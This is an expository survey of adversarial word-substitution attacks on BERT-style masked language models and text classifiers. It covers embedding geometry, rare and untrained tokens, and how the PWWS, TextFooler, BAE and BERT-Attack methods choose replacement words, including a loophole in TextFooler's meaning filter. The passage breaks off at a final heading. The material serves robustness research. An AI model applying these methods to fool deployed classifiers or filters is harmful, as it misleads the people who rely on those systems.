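# Adversarial word substitutions in the embedding space of masked language models

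## Masked language models, embeddings and word-substitution attacks

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018; RoBERTa and ALBERT are later models in the same family. The model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) and does all further computation on those vectors. Developers sometimes use these models to fill gaps, but more often use them as the starting point for classifiers that label texts by topic or sentiment.

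An adversarial word substitution replaces one or a few words of a text so that the model's output becomes wrong, although a human reader would still give the same answer. Because the model represents words as vectors, the geometry of those vectors might explain why some substitutions cause errors. The harmful replacements might lie close to the original word, unusually far from it, or in some odd region of the space. Testing any of these ideas requires first choosing which vectors, distance measure and model output to use.

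### From a film review to a prediction

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) uses the example film review "I highly recommend it", which is short enough to follow through BERT from start to finish.

Tokenization first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model takes in. According to *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the documentation for Google's code, the tokenizer for the version of BERT that ignores capitals lowercases the text and strips accents, splits off punctuation, and then breaks each remaining word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, but the surname "Johanson" becomes "johan" and "##son", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the vocabulary size as 30,000 tokens. All four words of the review have their own entries in the vocabulary,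 and the tokenizer adds a marker at each end, so the model receives six tokens: [CLS], "i", "highly", "recommend", "it", [SEP].

The two markers are special tokens, vocabulary entries with a technical role. BERT has five that matter here.

| Special token | Role |
|---|---|
| [CLS] | Opens every input; classifiers take its final vector as a summary of the whole text |
| [SEP] | Ends a text, and separates the two texts when the input is a pair |
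| [MASK] | Holds the place of a token that the model has to predict |
| [PAD] | Fills short texts up to a common length so that several can run together |
| [UNK] | Stands in for a string that the tokenizer cannot build from its vocabulary |

Next comes a table lookup. Each of the 30,000 tokens, special ones included, has one row in a table, and that row is the token's input embedding. It is the same for "recommend" in every sentence. The model adds two further learned vectors to it, one for the position in the sequence and one (the segment vector) that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second text of a pair. The vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is therefore

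$$x_i = e(t_i) + p_i + s_i$$

where $e(t_i)$ is the input embedding of the token, $p_i$ the position vector and $s_i$ the segment vector. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, each of these has 768 numbers.

The sequence then passes through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, to the left and to the right. After the first layer, the vector at "recommend" already depends on "highly" and "it". These vectors are called contextual embeddings, and the same token has a different one at each layer and in each sentence.

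What happens at the top depends on the use. To obtain a fill-in, someone replaces "recommend" with [MASK] and runs "I highly [MASK] it" through the model. From the final vector at the masked position the model computes a score $z_w$ for every vocabulary entry $w$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v)}$$

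The entry with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

This is also how BERT learns. During pre-training the procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random, and the training loss is the sum of $-\log P(t_i \mid \text{altered text})$ over the chosen positions, where $t_i$ is the original token. The loss is small when the model gives the original a high probability. The procedure does not always put [MASK] in the chosen position. It does so 80% of the time; 10% of the time it inserts a random token, and 10% of the time it leaves the original in place. Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with "my dog is hairy", which can become "my dog is [MASK]", "my dog is apple", or remain as it was. Their reason is that [MASK] never occurs in the later uses of the model, so a network that had only practised on [MASK] would face a mismatch. A side effect matters for the present subject.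 Random replacements make up about 1.5% of all tokens in pre-training, so BERT has had practice with substituted words, though only at recovering the original word and never at keeping a sentiment label steady. (BERT also trained on a second task, deciding whether one passage follows another.)

To obtain a sentiment label instead, developers fine-tune the model, which means that they continue training on labelled examples. They take the final vector $C$ at [CLS], multiply it by a small new weight matrix $W$ with one row per label, and apply a softmax:

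$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

A working classifier gives "positive" a probability near one for "I highly recommend it". In Devlin and colleagues' tests, BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Fine-tuning adjusts all the network's parameters, not just $W$, so the embedding table in a finished classifier differs somewhat from the one in the published BERT. Distances measured in one table therefore only approximate distances in the other.

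### Two possible victims

An attack on "BERT" can thus mean an attack on the masked language model's own fill-in predictions or on a classifier fine-tuned from that model.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, studied how models fill in a masked word. Given "Birds can [MASK]", BERT-large ranked "fly" first, with a log-probability of −0.5, and "talk" third at −2.8. Adding one word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", raised the log-probability of "talk" to −0.2 and lowered that of "fly" to −2.5. If these are natural logarithms, the probability of "talk" rose from about 6% to about 82%. They then tested the same change on questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. In the largest group, 7,034 facts from the knowledge base Wikidata, precision fell by 59.9 percentage points when the added word was a wrong answer that the model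 had already ranked highly, and by 22.1 points when it was a random word. Unlike word substitution, this method inserts a word and leaves the original ones in place. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) likewise examines pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning.

Most published attacks target classifiers. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks that alter individual tokens and sorts their goals into classification and sequence-to-sequence tasks such as translation. It does not list gap-filling as a goal. *Breaking BERT* (2021), which attacks a model that finds names in text, likewise reports that earlier attacks of this type concentrated on classification and on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

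What counts as an error depends on which model is attacked. A film review keeps its sentiment when a good synonym replaces one of its words, so the correct label is known in advance. But when a model predicts a masked word, a substitution elsewhere in the sentence can change the correct answer. If "Paris" replaces "Munich" in "Munich is located in [MASK]", the prediction ought to change.

### What counts as an adversarial substitution

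Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a compact definition. Let $X$ be the original text, $X_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one and $F$ the model. Then $X_{\text{adv}}$ is adversarial if

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the attacker sets. In a word substitution the two texts are identical except at one or a few positions, where an attack word $w'$ stands in place of the original $w$. Attacks differ in how they search for $w'$, but they all need these parts: an original text, a replacement, a constraint on similarity and a changed output.

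Chiang and Lee set more conditions. The model must classify the original text correctly, which the formula above does not require. Without that condition, a substitution that corrected a mistake would count as a success. The altered text must also keep the meaning, introduce no new grammatical errors, share most of its words with the original and look natural. Their film review example shows why the condition about meaning matters. WordNet, a lexical database, lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but for different senses of the word. "I highly commend it" still praises a film, while "I highly urge it" is hardly a film review. If a classifier switched to "negative" on the second text, the first half of the formula would hold, and whether the attack counted as a success would depend on how well $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures the change in meaning. In practice $\mathrm{Sim}$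 is itself the output of a model. Jin and colleagues encode both texts as vectors with a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and compare the vectors.

An attack can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, or targeted at one particular wrong label. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, as in most sentiment tasks.

### Transfer from one model to another

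An attacker often has no access to the model that matters. One way round this is to build the adversarial text against a model of one's own and then try it on the other. The first is the source model and the second the target model, and an adversarial text transfers if it fools both. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, define the transfer rate as the percentage of adversarial texts made on source model $s$ that target model $t$ misclassifies:

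$$r(s,t) = \frac{\text{number of texts in } A_s \text{ that } t \text{ misclassifies}}{\text{number of texts in } A_s}$$

Here $A_s$ is a set of texts that fool $s$. Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts on each source model and tested 500 of the successful attacks on the other models. The transfer rate from $s$ to $t$ can differ from the rate from $t$ to $s$. It also reflects the target's general weakness as well as the effect of the attack, because a fragile model will misclassify many altered texts whatever their origin. For some comparisons they therefore subtract a base rate, which they measure by training two models with the target's architecture from different random initializations and transferring texts between them.

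Replacing a single word can mislead many classifiers at once. In one study, a news item said that lawmakers had decided "to cut the space agency's budget", and replacing "cut" with "contract" made all 63 classifiers tested give a wrong topic. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) gives a small example in which the results varied more between models. It used three versions of a gloomy financial text, which differed only in whether they described stability as "hapless", "short" or "inadequate". BERT labelled all three "positive", with confidence between 74.8% and 89.7%. ELECTRA, a related model, also labelled them "positive", but never with more than 52.7% confidence, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, kept the right label each time. Three variants of one text are too few to estimate how often attacks transfer between models, but they show that a yes-or-no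 count of transfer can treat a near tie and a confident error alike.

### Measuring closeness

Two measures of closeness between vectors $u$ and $v$ dominate the literature. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles; many papers use $1 - \cos(u,v)$ as a distance. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

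$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_{k} (u_k - v_k)^2}$$

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently. Take $u = (1, 0)$, $v = (3, 0)$ and $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. The vector $v$ has the higher cosine similarity to $u$ (1, against 0.8 for $w$), but $w$ is closer in Euclidean distance (about 0.63, against 2 for $v$). The two rankings are guaranteed to match only when all vectors have the same length. A cosine of 0.5 is also hard to interpret on its own, because in some models even unrelated words score high. It can be compared with a random-word baseline, which is the same measurement with a replacement drawn at random from the vocabulary.

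The choice of space matters as much as the choice of formula, and there are three candidates.

- **Input embeddings** are the rows of BERT's lookup table. Each token has one point, whatever its sense, so "bank" lies in the same place for a deposit and for a river.
- **Contextual embeddings** are the vectors at later layers. Comparing an original word with its replacement here means running both sentences through the model and choosing a layer, and the answer holds for that sentence and that layer.
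- **Separate word vectors** come from outside the model. GloVe, a widely used set from 2014, derives them from how often words occur together in a large corpus. These sets cover whole words, so a word with one GloVe vector may correspond to several tokens in BERT and have no single input embedding there.

GloVe gives antonyms similar vectors because they appear in almost the same contexts, a well-known weakness for this purpose. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) corrects for this by adjusting existing vectors, using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from lexical databases. The procedure minimises three penalties. The first penalises antonym pairs whose vectors are less than a right angle apart, and the second penalises synonym pairs whose vectors point in different directions. The third penalises moving words apart if they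 were neighbours at the start, which preserves most of the original arrangement. The result is called a counter-fitted embedding.

In GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey", "costly" and the antonym "inexpensive". After counter-fitting, "pricey" and "costly" are still on the list, but "inexpensive" is not. An attack that took its candidates from GloVe could therefore replace "expensive" with "inexpensive", reversing the meaning, and still treat the swap as a small change because the two vectors are close.

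BERT's predictions add another notion of closeness, in which two words are close if they fit the same gap. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) points out that "I like the dog" is as fluent as "I like the cat", and that the masked language model does not separate synonyms from antonyms. According to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), counter-fitted neighbours tend to be synonyms but may not suit the sentence, whereas BERT's fill-ins suit the sentence but may change its meaning. Neither observation measures the distance between BERT's vectors.

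Jin and colleagues draw up to 50 candidate replacements for each word and require each to have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original in the counter-fitted embedding space. The BERT classifier under attack has its own embedding table, which is not used in the selection, so a replacement that is close to the original word in the counter-fitted space could be far from it in BERT's.

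## Where common, rare and special tokens lie in the embedding space

Whether a replacement word counts as far from the original in BERT's own embedding table depends on how far apart the entries usually are. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) defines a token's neighbours as the few tokens closest to it in the whole vocabulary, excluding the token itself. It adds that fine-tuning changes the table only slightly, so a map of the pre-trained vocabulary should roughly hold for a classifier too.

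### From cosine to distance

For two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$, the Euclidean distance follows directly:

$$d(u,v)^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2c, \qquad d(u,v) = \sqrt{2-2c}$$

If a word's nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.6 with it, the neighbour lies 0.89 away. An unrelated word at a right angle, with a cosine of 0, lies 1.41 away, which is 58% farther. Chance alone would produce an angle close to a right angle, because two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero in 95% of cases.

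Now suppose that unrelated words in some model have an average cosine of 0.4. They are then only 1.10 away, 22% farther than the neighbour, which is still at 0.9. A distance of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the average distance between random words in the same space.

### Nearest-neighbour distances in BERT-tiny

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed the distance from every token to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, which has 30,522 vocabulary entries but only 128 numbers per vector. They measured distance as the largest gap between two vectors on any single coordinate, $\max_k |u_k - v_k|$.

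| Smallest | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.134 |

Half of all tokens have their nearest neighbour between 0.093 and 0.119 away, so most of the vocabulary is about equally sparse and very tight pairs are uncommon. Zhang and colleagues needed these distances for comparison with the input changes their method covers. The method proves that a model's attention pattern stays stable when no input coordinate moves by more than a set limit, typically 0.001 or 0.002. The closest pair of tokens in the vocabulary is 15 to 30 times that far apart, so the guarantee covers small continuous changes to the vectors but no word substitutions.

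The table's largest-coordinate distances can't be converted into Euclidean distances like those in the previous example. With 128 coordinates, a largest-coordinate distance of 0.106 could correspond to a Euclidean distance anywhere from 0.106 to about 1.20, depending on how much the other coordinates differ. The table also lacks a random-word baseline, so it doesn't show whether a word's nearest neighbour is typically much closer than a random word. The results may differ for BERT-base, which has six times as many coordinates.

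### Vector length

The norm of a vector is its length. In static word vectors such as word2vec, the norm carries information about how important a word is. In BERT an operation called layer normalization largely removes that information. It subtracts from a vector $x$ the average of its own coordinates, written $\mu$, and rescales the result:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{x - \mu}{\lVert x - \mu \rVert}$$

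*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) interprets layer normalisation as placing every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For BERT-base, the radius is about 27.7. Learned parameters then stretch the sphere along each coordinate and shift its centre. Molina tested this interpretation on GPT-2, which predicts the next word, but the algebra is the same in any network that uses layer normalisation. BERT applies it at the end of each layer, so its contextual embeddings all have similar lengths. BERT also normalises the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before the first layer. A long row in the input embedding table can outweigh the position vector in that sum, but its length has little effect after that.

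Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured what remains. They ran 739,106 sentences from a corpus of books through BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 in two sizes each, which gave about 12 million contextual embeddings, and grouped the vectors by token. For the set $X_t$ of all vectors of token $t$, three quantities obey an identity from elementary statistics:

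$$Q(X_t) = M(X_t) + V(X_t)$$

$Q$ is the mean squared length of the individual vectors, $M$ is the squared length of their average, and $V$ is their variance around that average. In the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, $Q$ hardly differs between tokens, so a token with a larger $M$ must have a smaller $V$. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, "once" has $Q = 494.1$ and "winked" has $Q = 485.6$, so the individual vectors of both words are about 22 units long. But $M$ is 239.9 for "once" and 404.5 for "winked". The vectors of "once" point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged, while those of "winked" stay close together.

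When all vectors have about the same length, the average cosine between two occurrences of a token is close to $M/Q$, which is about 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". Two uses of "once" in different sentences are thus less alike than the nearest neighbours in the example above, and a single cosine threshold would affect the two words very differently.

### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

A space is anisotropic if its vectors tend to point in similar directions, so that even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. The ratio $M/Q$, computed over all vectors of all tokens, measures this because it approximates the average cosine of a random pair. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the ratio generally rises from layer to layer in all six models, which agrees with earlier studies that averaged the cosines of randomly sampled pairs. In deeper layers, less of the remaining variance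 comes from differences between tokens and more from differences between occurrences of the same token. The random-word baseline for the same kind of word swap therefore differs between layer 2 and layer 11, and a distance measured at one layer is a poor guide to distances at another.

Part of the common direction comes from a few coordinates. For example, two 768-dimensional vectors might share a large value in one coordinate and be orthogonal over the other 767. If the shared coordinate accounts for 40% of each vector's squared length, their cosine is 0.4, all of it due to that coordinate.

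BERT has coordinates of this type. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) study dimensions in which the layer normalization parameters are unusually large throughout the network. BERT-base has two, numbered 308 and 381, and RoBERTa-base has two, numbered 77 and 588. A separately trained copy of BERT-base had them at 218 and 674, so the positions depend on the training run. When the researchers set both outlier dimensions to zero in a fine-tuned BERT-base, accuracy on MNLI, a standard test of textual entailment, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing two random dimensions left it at 84.5%.

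The size of a token's vector along the outlier dimensions depends on how often the token occurred in pre-training. Puccetti and colleagues encoded a set of Wikipedia texts and measured the correlation between size and frequency at each layer. For dimension 308, the correlation was strong in the first layers and weakened towards the last; for dimension 381, it peaked in the middle layers. It was much weaker for random dimensions. The correlation remained when they excluded [CLS] and [SEP], which are very frequent and always in the same places. Without the outlier dimensions, BERT also filled masked positions with common tokens more often and with rare ones less often. The cosine similarity between two BERT vectors therefore reflects similarity in frequency as well as in meaning.

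### Frequent and rare tokens

In English BERT, frequent words cluster near the centre of the embedding space, while rare words lie farther out and are more sparsely distributed. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) and *An Isotropy Analysis* (2021) both attribute similar observations to Li and colleagues (2020). *Learning to Perturb* also repeated part of the measurement on BERT's input embeddings. It ranked tokens by frequency in SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, down to rank 10,000, and measured Euclidean distances to the nearest neighbours on a sample of 100 examples. Rare tokens again lay farther from their neighbours.

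The position relative to the origin generalizes less well than the sparseness. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) examined words from 500 Wikipedia sentences each in English, Spanish and Arabic. It found the reverse in multilingual BERT, with rare words near the origin and frequent words far from it. In both models, words of similar frequency formed their own regions.

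Before BERT, *FRAGE* (2018) had also found rare words near the origin, and it offered a reason. Training starts every word vector near the origin and moves a vector mainly when its word turns up in the text. Frequent words moved about twice as far as rare ones on average, and the rare ones stayed close to where they began. More than 90% of a rare word's nearest neighbours were themselves rare words, usually with no relation in meaning. If BERT's table behaves similarly, swapping a rare word for its nearest neighbour may bring in an unrelated rare word. (The rarest words of all have no row of their own in BERT's table.)

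Frequency also affects how widely a word's contextual embeddings scatter. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, averaged BERT's last four layers and measured the smallest ball containing the embeddings of ten occurrences of a word. Across 500 words, the ball's radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They also trained simple classifiers, with one example per word, to identify a word from one of its embeddings. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in the pre-training data and 40% for those that occurred more than 10 million times. Multiple meanings explain part of this difference, since words with many senses also had high error rates. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found a matching trend in BERT's sixth layer, where $V$ rises with frequency, $M$ falls, and $Q$ stays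 nearly flat.

This scatter distorts similarity scores. Zhou and colleagues fitted a line to predict human similarity ratings of word pairs in context, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the cosine between their vectors. For "alcohol" and "chemistry", whose vectors occupy a small region, the line predicted 5.8, but people gave 3.6. For "eliminate" and "out", whose vectors occupy a large region, it predicted 0.76, but people gave 4.4. In a follow-up, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words even after controlling for multiple meanings. An attack that required the same minimum cosine everywhere in BERT's contextual space would therefore be too strict with common words and too lenient with rare ones.

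The norm cannot correct for this because layer normalization keeps it nearly constant. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT instead gives frequent tokens less weight when it mixes information from different positions, so it may not need the norm to mark which tokens are important.

### Swapping each token for its nearest neighbour

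In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) used a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned to label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In each review, they replaced one token at a time with the vocabulary entry with the highest cosine similarity to it. They then measured the shift $\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert$, where $E(x)$ denotes the embeddings of the whole review $x$, and $x'$ is the altered review.

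At the input table this shift has a simple meaning. Only one token changes, so the position and segment vectors cancel:

$$E(x) - E(x') = e(t_i) - e(t_i')$$

The result is the distance between two rows of the table and does not depend on the rest of the review, although layer normalization after the sum would change the exact values. The first two experiments therefore in effect measure how isolated each token is.

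In the first, Conti and colleagues found the five tokens with the smallest shifts in each of 500 reviews and counted how often each token appeared. Most were punctuation marks and numbers. They repeated the count with three measures of the shift: the sum of coordinate differences, the Euclidean distance, and the largest coordinate difference. The counts correlated at 0.99 for every pair of measures. Among the 20 most frequent tokens, which made up 90% of the cases, the rank correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.96.

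They connect this agreement with the theorem that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, but the theorem is too weak to explain it. In 768 dimensions, it allows the Euclidean distance to exceed the largest coordinate difference by any factor up to about 28, so the rankings could still differ considerably. Their agreement is instead a property of BERT's embedding table, and it suggests that the choice among these measures matters little for the most common tokens. They expect weaker agreement for rare tokens. The counts also favour tokens that occur in nearly every review, since a comma has hundreds of chances to make the list and an unusual adjective may have only one.

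The second experiment avoids that problem by sorting tokens by frequency first. The researchers rescaled the logarithm of each token's count to run from 0 to 1, divided the range into ten bins and drew 50 sentences per bin (fewer in the top bins, which hold fewer than 50 different tokens). The shift fell steadily as tokens became more common. They suggest that common tokens are more likely to have a close equivalent in the vocabulary, while a rare token's nearest neighbour is often a poor match. They did not separately test whether the neighbours of rare tokens are worse in meaning. The result agrees with the older finding that rare tokens lie in sparse regions and extends it to a fine-tuned classifier.

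The third experiment measured how the five smallest swaps in each of 500 reviews affected each layer of the network. The mean Euclidean distance between the original and the altered review grew from layer to layer, then fell at the last one. The spread between reviews also grew. The two swaps with the smallest initial shifts kept smaller shifts than the others as the distance grew, and the other three were almost indistinguishable from each other. Conti and colleagues attribute the drop at the last layer to fine-tuning, which adapts that layer to the two labels.

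The architecture should produce some of this growth. The two reviews differ at only one position at the input, but after a few layers of self-attention, every position can differ slightly and add to the total. The study has no random-word baseline, so we cannot tell whether the difference grows faster or slower after a nearest-neighbour swap than after any other swap. It measured movement rather than label changes, and covered only one model and one task.

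### Special tokens

[CLS], [SEP] and [MASK] occur constantly in pre-training, so they are among the best-trained entries in the input embedding table. The evidence on where they lie is indirect. It comes from taking a word's vector at a deep layer and looking for the closest rows of that table, as Conti and colleagues did for the word "ashamed" in one review.

| Layer | Five closest entries in the input table |
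|---|---|
| Input | ashamed, embarrassed, proud, shame, afraid |
| 5 | ashamed, embarrassed, shame, sorry, proud |
| 8 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, [SEP], bad |
| 10 | [SEP], ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | [SEP], [CLS], later, is, and |
| 12 | [SEP], 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

At the input, the neighbours include "proud", which is close to an opposite. BERT's own embedding table thus places near-opposites close together, a weakness that counter-fitting removes from GloVe. From layer 8 on, [SEP] moves up the list, and by layer 12 the word itself is no longer on it. *Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022) shows a similar progression in pre-trained BERT-base without fine-tuning. For "prepare" in a sentence about hot air balloons, the ten closest entries at layer 1 were mostly forms of the word and near-synonyms. At layer 6, [CLS] was first and [MASK] third. At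 layer 12, [CLS], [MASK] and [SEP] were the top three, and "prepare" was tenth.

This does not mean that "prepare" and [CLS] are neighbours in the embedding table, since no special token was on the list at layer 1. One possible explanation is anisotropy. If the vectors at a deep layer have an average cosine of 0.4 with one another, their average cosine with their common direction is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. A table row pointing in that direction would rank above a true synonym with a cosine of 0.6, and it would do so for almost every word. Attention may also contribute. Puccetti and colleagues show heads in BERT's tenth layer in which nearly every position attends to the special tokens and punctuation, so parts of those vectors are added to all the others. In their example, this pattern vanished when they removed the two outlier dimensions.

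These results do not include the norms or neighbours of special tokens in the input table. The BERT-tiny figures cover the whole vocabulary but do not separate special tokens from words.

### Little-trained tokens

Training does little to determine the embeddings of [PAD], [UNK] and the placeholders that BERT's developers reserved for later use. Models are designed to ignore [PAD] positions, [UNK] is rare in English text, and the placeholders do not occur in text.

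The clearest measurements of such tokens come from GPT-J, which predicts the next token and is not a masked language model. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a report on work from January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins computed the centroid (the average position) of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. The tokens' mean distance from the centroid was 1.00, but some odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", "EStreamFrame" and various control characters, were only about 0.06 away. These strings were probably common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the model. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the strings' vectors stayed near their random starting values, which would be an extreme case of *FRAGE*'s explanation for rare words.

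A token near the centroid is closer to other tokens, on average, than they are to each other. For any point $p$, the mean squared distance to all tokens equals the squared distance from $p$ to the centroid plus the mean squared distance of the tokens from the centroid. Using GPT-J's figures and assuming that all ordinary tokens are about 1.00 from the centroid, an odd token lies about 1.00 from a typical word, while two typical words lie about 1.41 apart. The odd tokens therefore appear in the neighbour lists of unrelated words. Statisticians call such points hubs, and Rumbelow and Watkins report that the same strings were near almost any token they tried, by cosine distance. An attack that searched this table for close replacements without a filter could repeatedly select them.

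Lack of training leaves a token's position unrelated to its meaning, but whether that position is near the centroid or far from it varies between models. In the smallest GPT-2, the odd tokens lay nearest the centroid, at a distance of about 1.53, compared with a mean of 3.39. In the largest GPT-2, they were among the farthest, at about 3.33, compared with a mean of 1.84, and common tokens such as " It" and " That" lay nearest.

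BERT's training differs from GPT-J's in two respects that bear on its own unused entries. First, BERT sometimes inserts a random token into the text. If that draw covers the whole vocabulary, each entry, used or not, appears as an input about once in two million tokens, which is rare but not never. Second, BERT uses the input table again to compute its predictions. The score of entry $w$ is the dot product of its row $e(w)$ with a vector $h$ computed at the masked position, plus a constant. When the correct token is $t$, the gradient of the training loss for that row through the prediction step is

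$$\frac{\partial(-\log P(t))}{\partial e(w)} = \bigl(P(w) - \mathbf{1}[w = t]\bigr)\, h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[w=t]$ is 1 if $w$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For an entry that is never correct, the bracket is always positive, so every masked position pushes its row slightly away from $h$. All unused entries receive nearly the same pushes and should drift in the same direction, ending up close to one another. GPT-J has a separate output table, so its unused input rows get no such push. Both GPT-2 models do share one table, however, and their odd tokens ended up in opposite places, so the gradient alone does not predict whether BERT's unused entries lie near the centre of its vocabulary or at the edge.

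## How attacks choose replacement words, and whether the meaning survives

For each word of the text, an attack makes a short list of candidate replacements and tries only those, not BERT's whole vocabulary. The source of the list therefore largely determines where in the embedding space the attack word can be. A list of fifty candidates covers less than 0.2% of the vocabulary. Special tokens and unused placeholders are unlikely to be on the list, whether it comes from a thesaurus, which contains only words, or from BERT, which learns to give very low scores to tokens that are never the right answer for a gap.

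Four attacks from 2019 and 2020 have become the standard examples, and they share a greedy routine. Each ranks the words of a text by how far the classifier's probability for the correct label falls when the attack deletes or hides the word. It then works down the ranking, tries the candidates for each word and keeps the most damaging one, until the label changes. (Other attacks use the classifier's gradient to choose words.)

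### Four sources of candidates

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that considers every synonym the thesaurus WordNet lists for a word, whatever the sense. In the paper's examples, "laughable" replaces "funny" and "atomic" replaces "nuclear". For names of people, places and organisations, PWWS also considers the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label. Because that name occurs only under other labels, it gives the classifier real evidence for them. PWWS sets no similarity threshold. The version in TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, takes replacements only from WordNet and adds just two rules, which protect stop words ("the", "when") and words it has already changed.

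TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, takes its candidate replacements from a word's neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and keeps only those with the same part of speech. It then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to check that the altered sentence is close in meaning to the original. If several candidates change the model's prediction, TextFooler picks the one that gives the most similar sentence.

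*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaces the chosen word with [MASK] and takes a masked language model's 50 most probable fill-ins as candidates. Garg and Ramakrishnan argue against using a fixed list of neighbours with the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym of "poor" might be "broke", while a model that uses the context might produce "terrible". BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones, but only its replacement mode is word substitution.

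BERT-Attack feeds the sentence to the masked language model with the original word still in place and takes the most probable predictions at that position. *BERT-ATTACK* reports that this gives candidates closer in meaning to the original word, and that one pass through the model produces candidates for every position in the text. When a rare word consists of several tokens, the attack combines the predictions for each token and keeps the combinations that the model scores as most plausible, so it can produce words that have no single row in BERT's embedding table.

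In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran all four attacks with TextAttack's implementations. Some of their thresholds differ from those in the original papers and are marked "later run" in the table.

| Attack | Candidates for each word | Word filter | Sentence-encoder cosine, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
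| PWWS | All WordNet synonyms | None | None |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Counter-fitted cosine of 0.7 (later run: 0.5); same part of speech | 0.878 (later run) |
| BAE | Top 50 fill-ins, word masked | Same part of speech | 0.8 (later run: 0.936) |
| BERT-Attack | Top 48 predictions, word visible (later run) | No stop words; no listed antonyms in sentiment tasks | 0.2 (later run) |

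The only similarity threshold for single words applies in the counter-fitted space, and the sentence thresholds apply in the Universal Sentence Encoder's space. None of them limits how far a replacement word can be from the original in the classifier's own embedding table.

TextFooler's sentence filter is also weaker than its threshold suggests. Hauser and colleagues found that it compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original, and Jin and colleagues' own pseudocode does the same. The threshold cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Three steps of that size in the same direction would each pass the filter, but together they would turn the sentence vector by 86 degrees, to a cosine of about 0.07 with the original.

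### Why a masked model proposes antonyms

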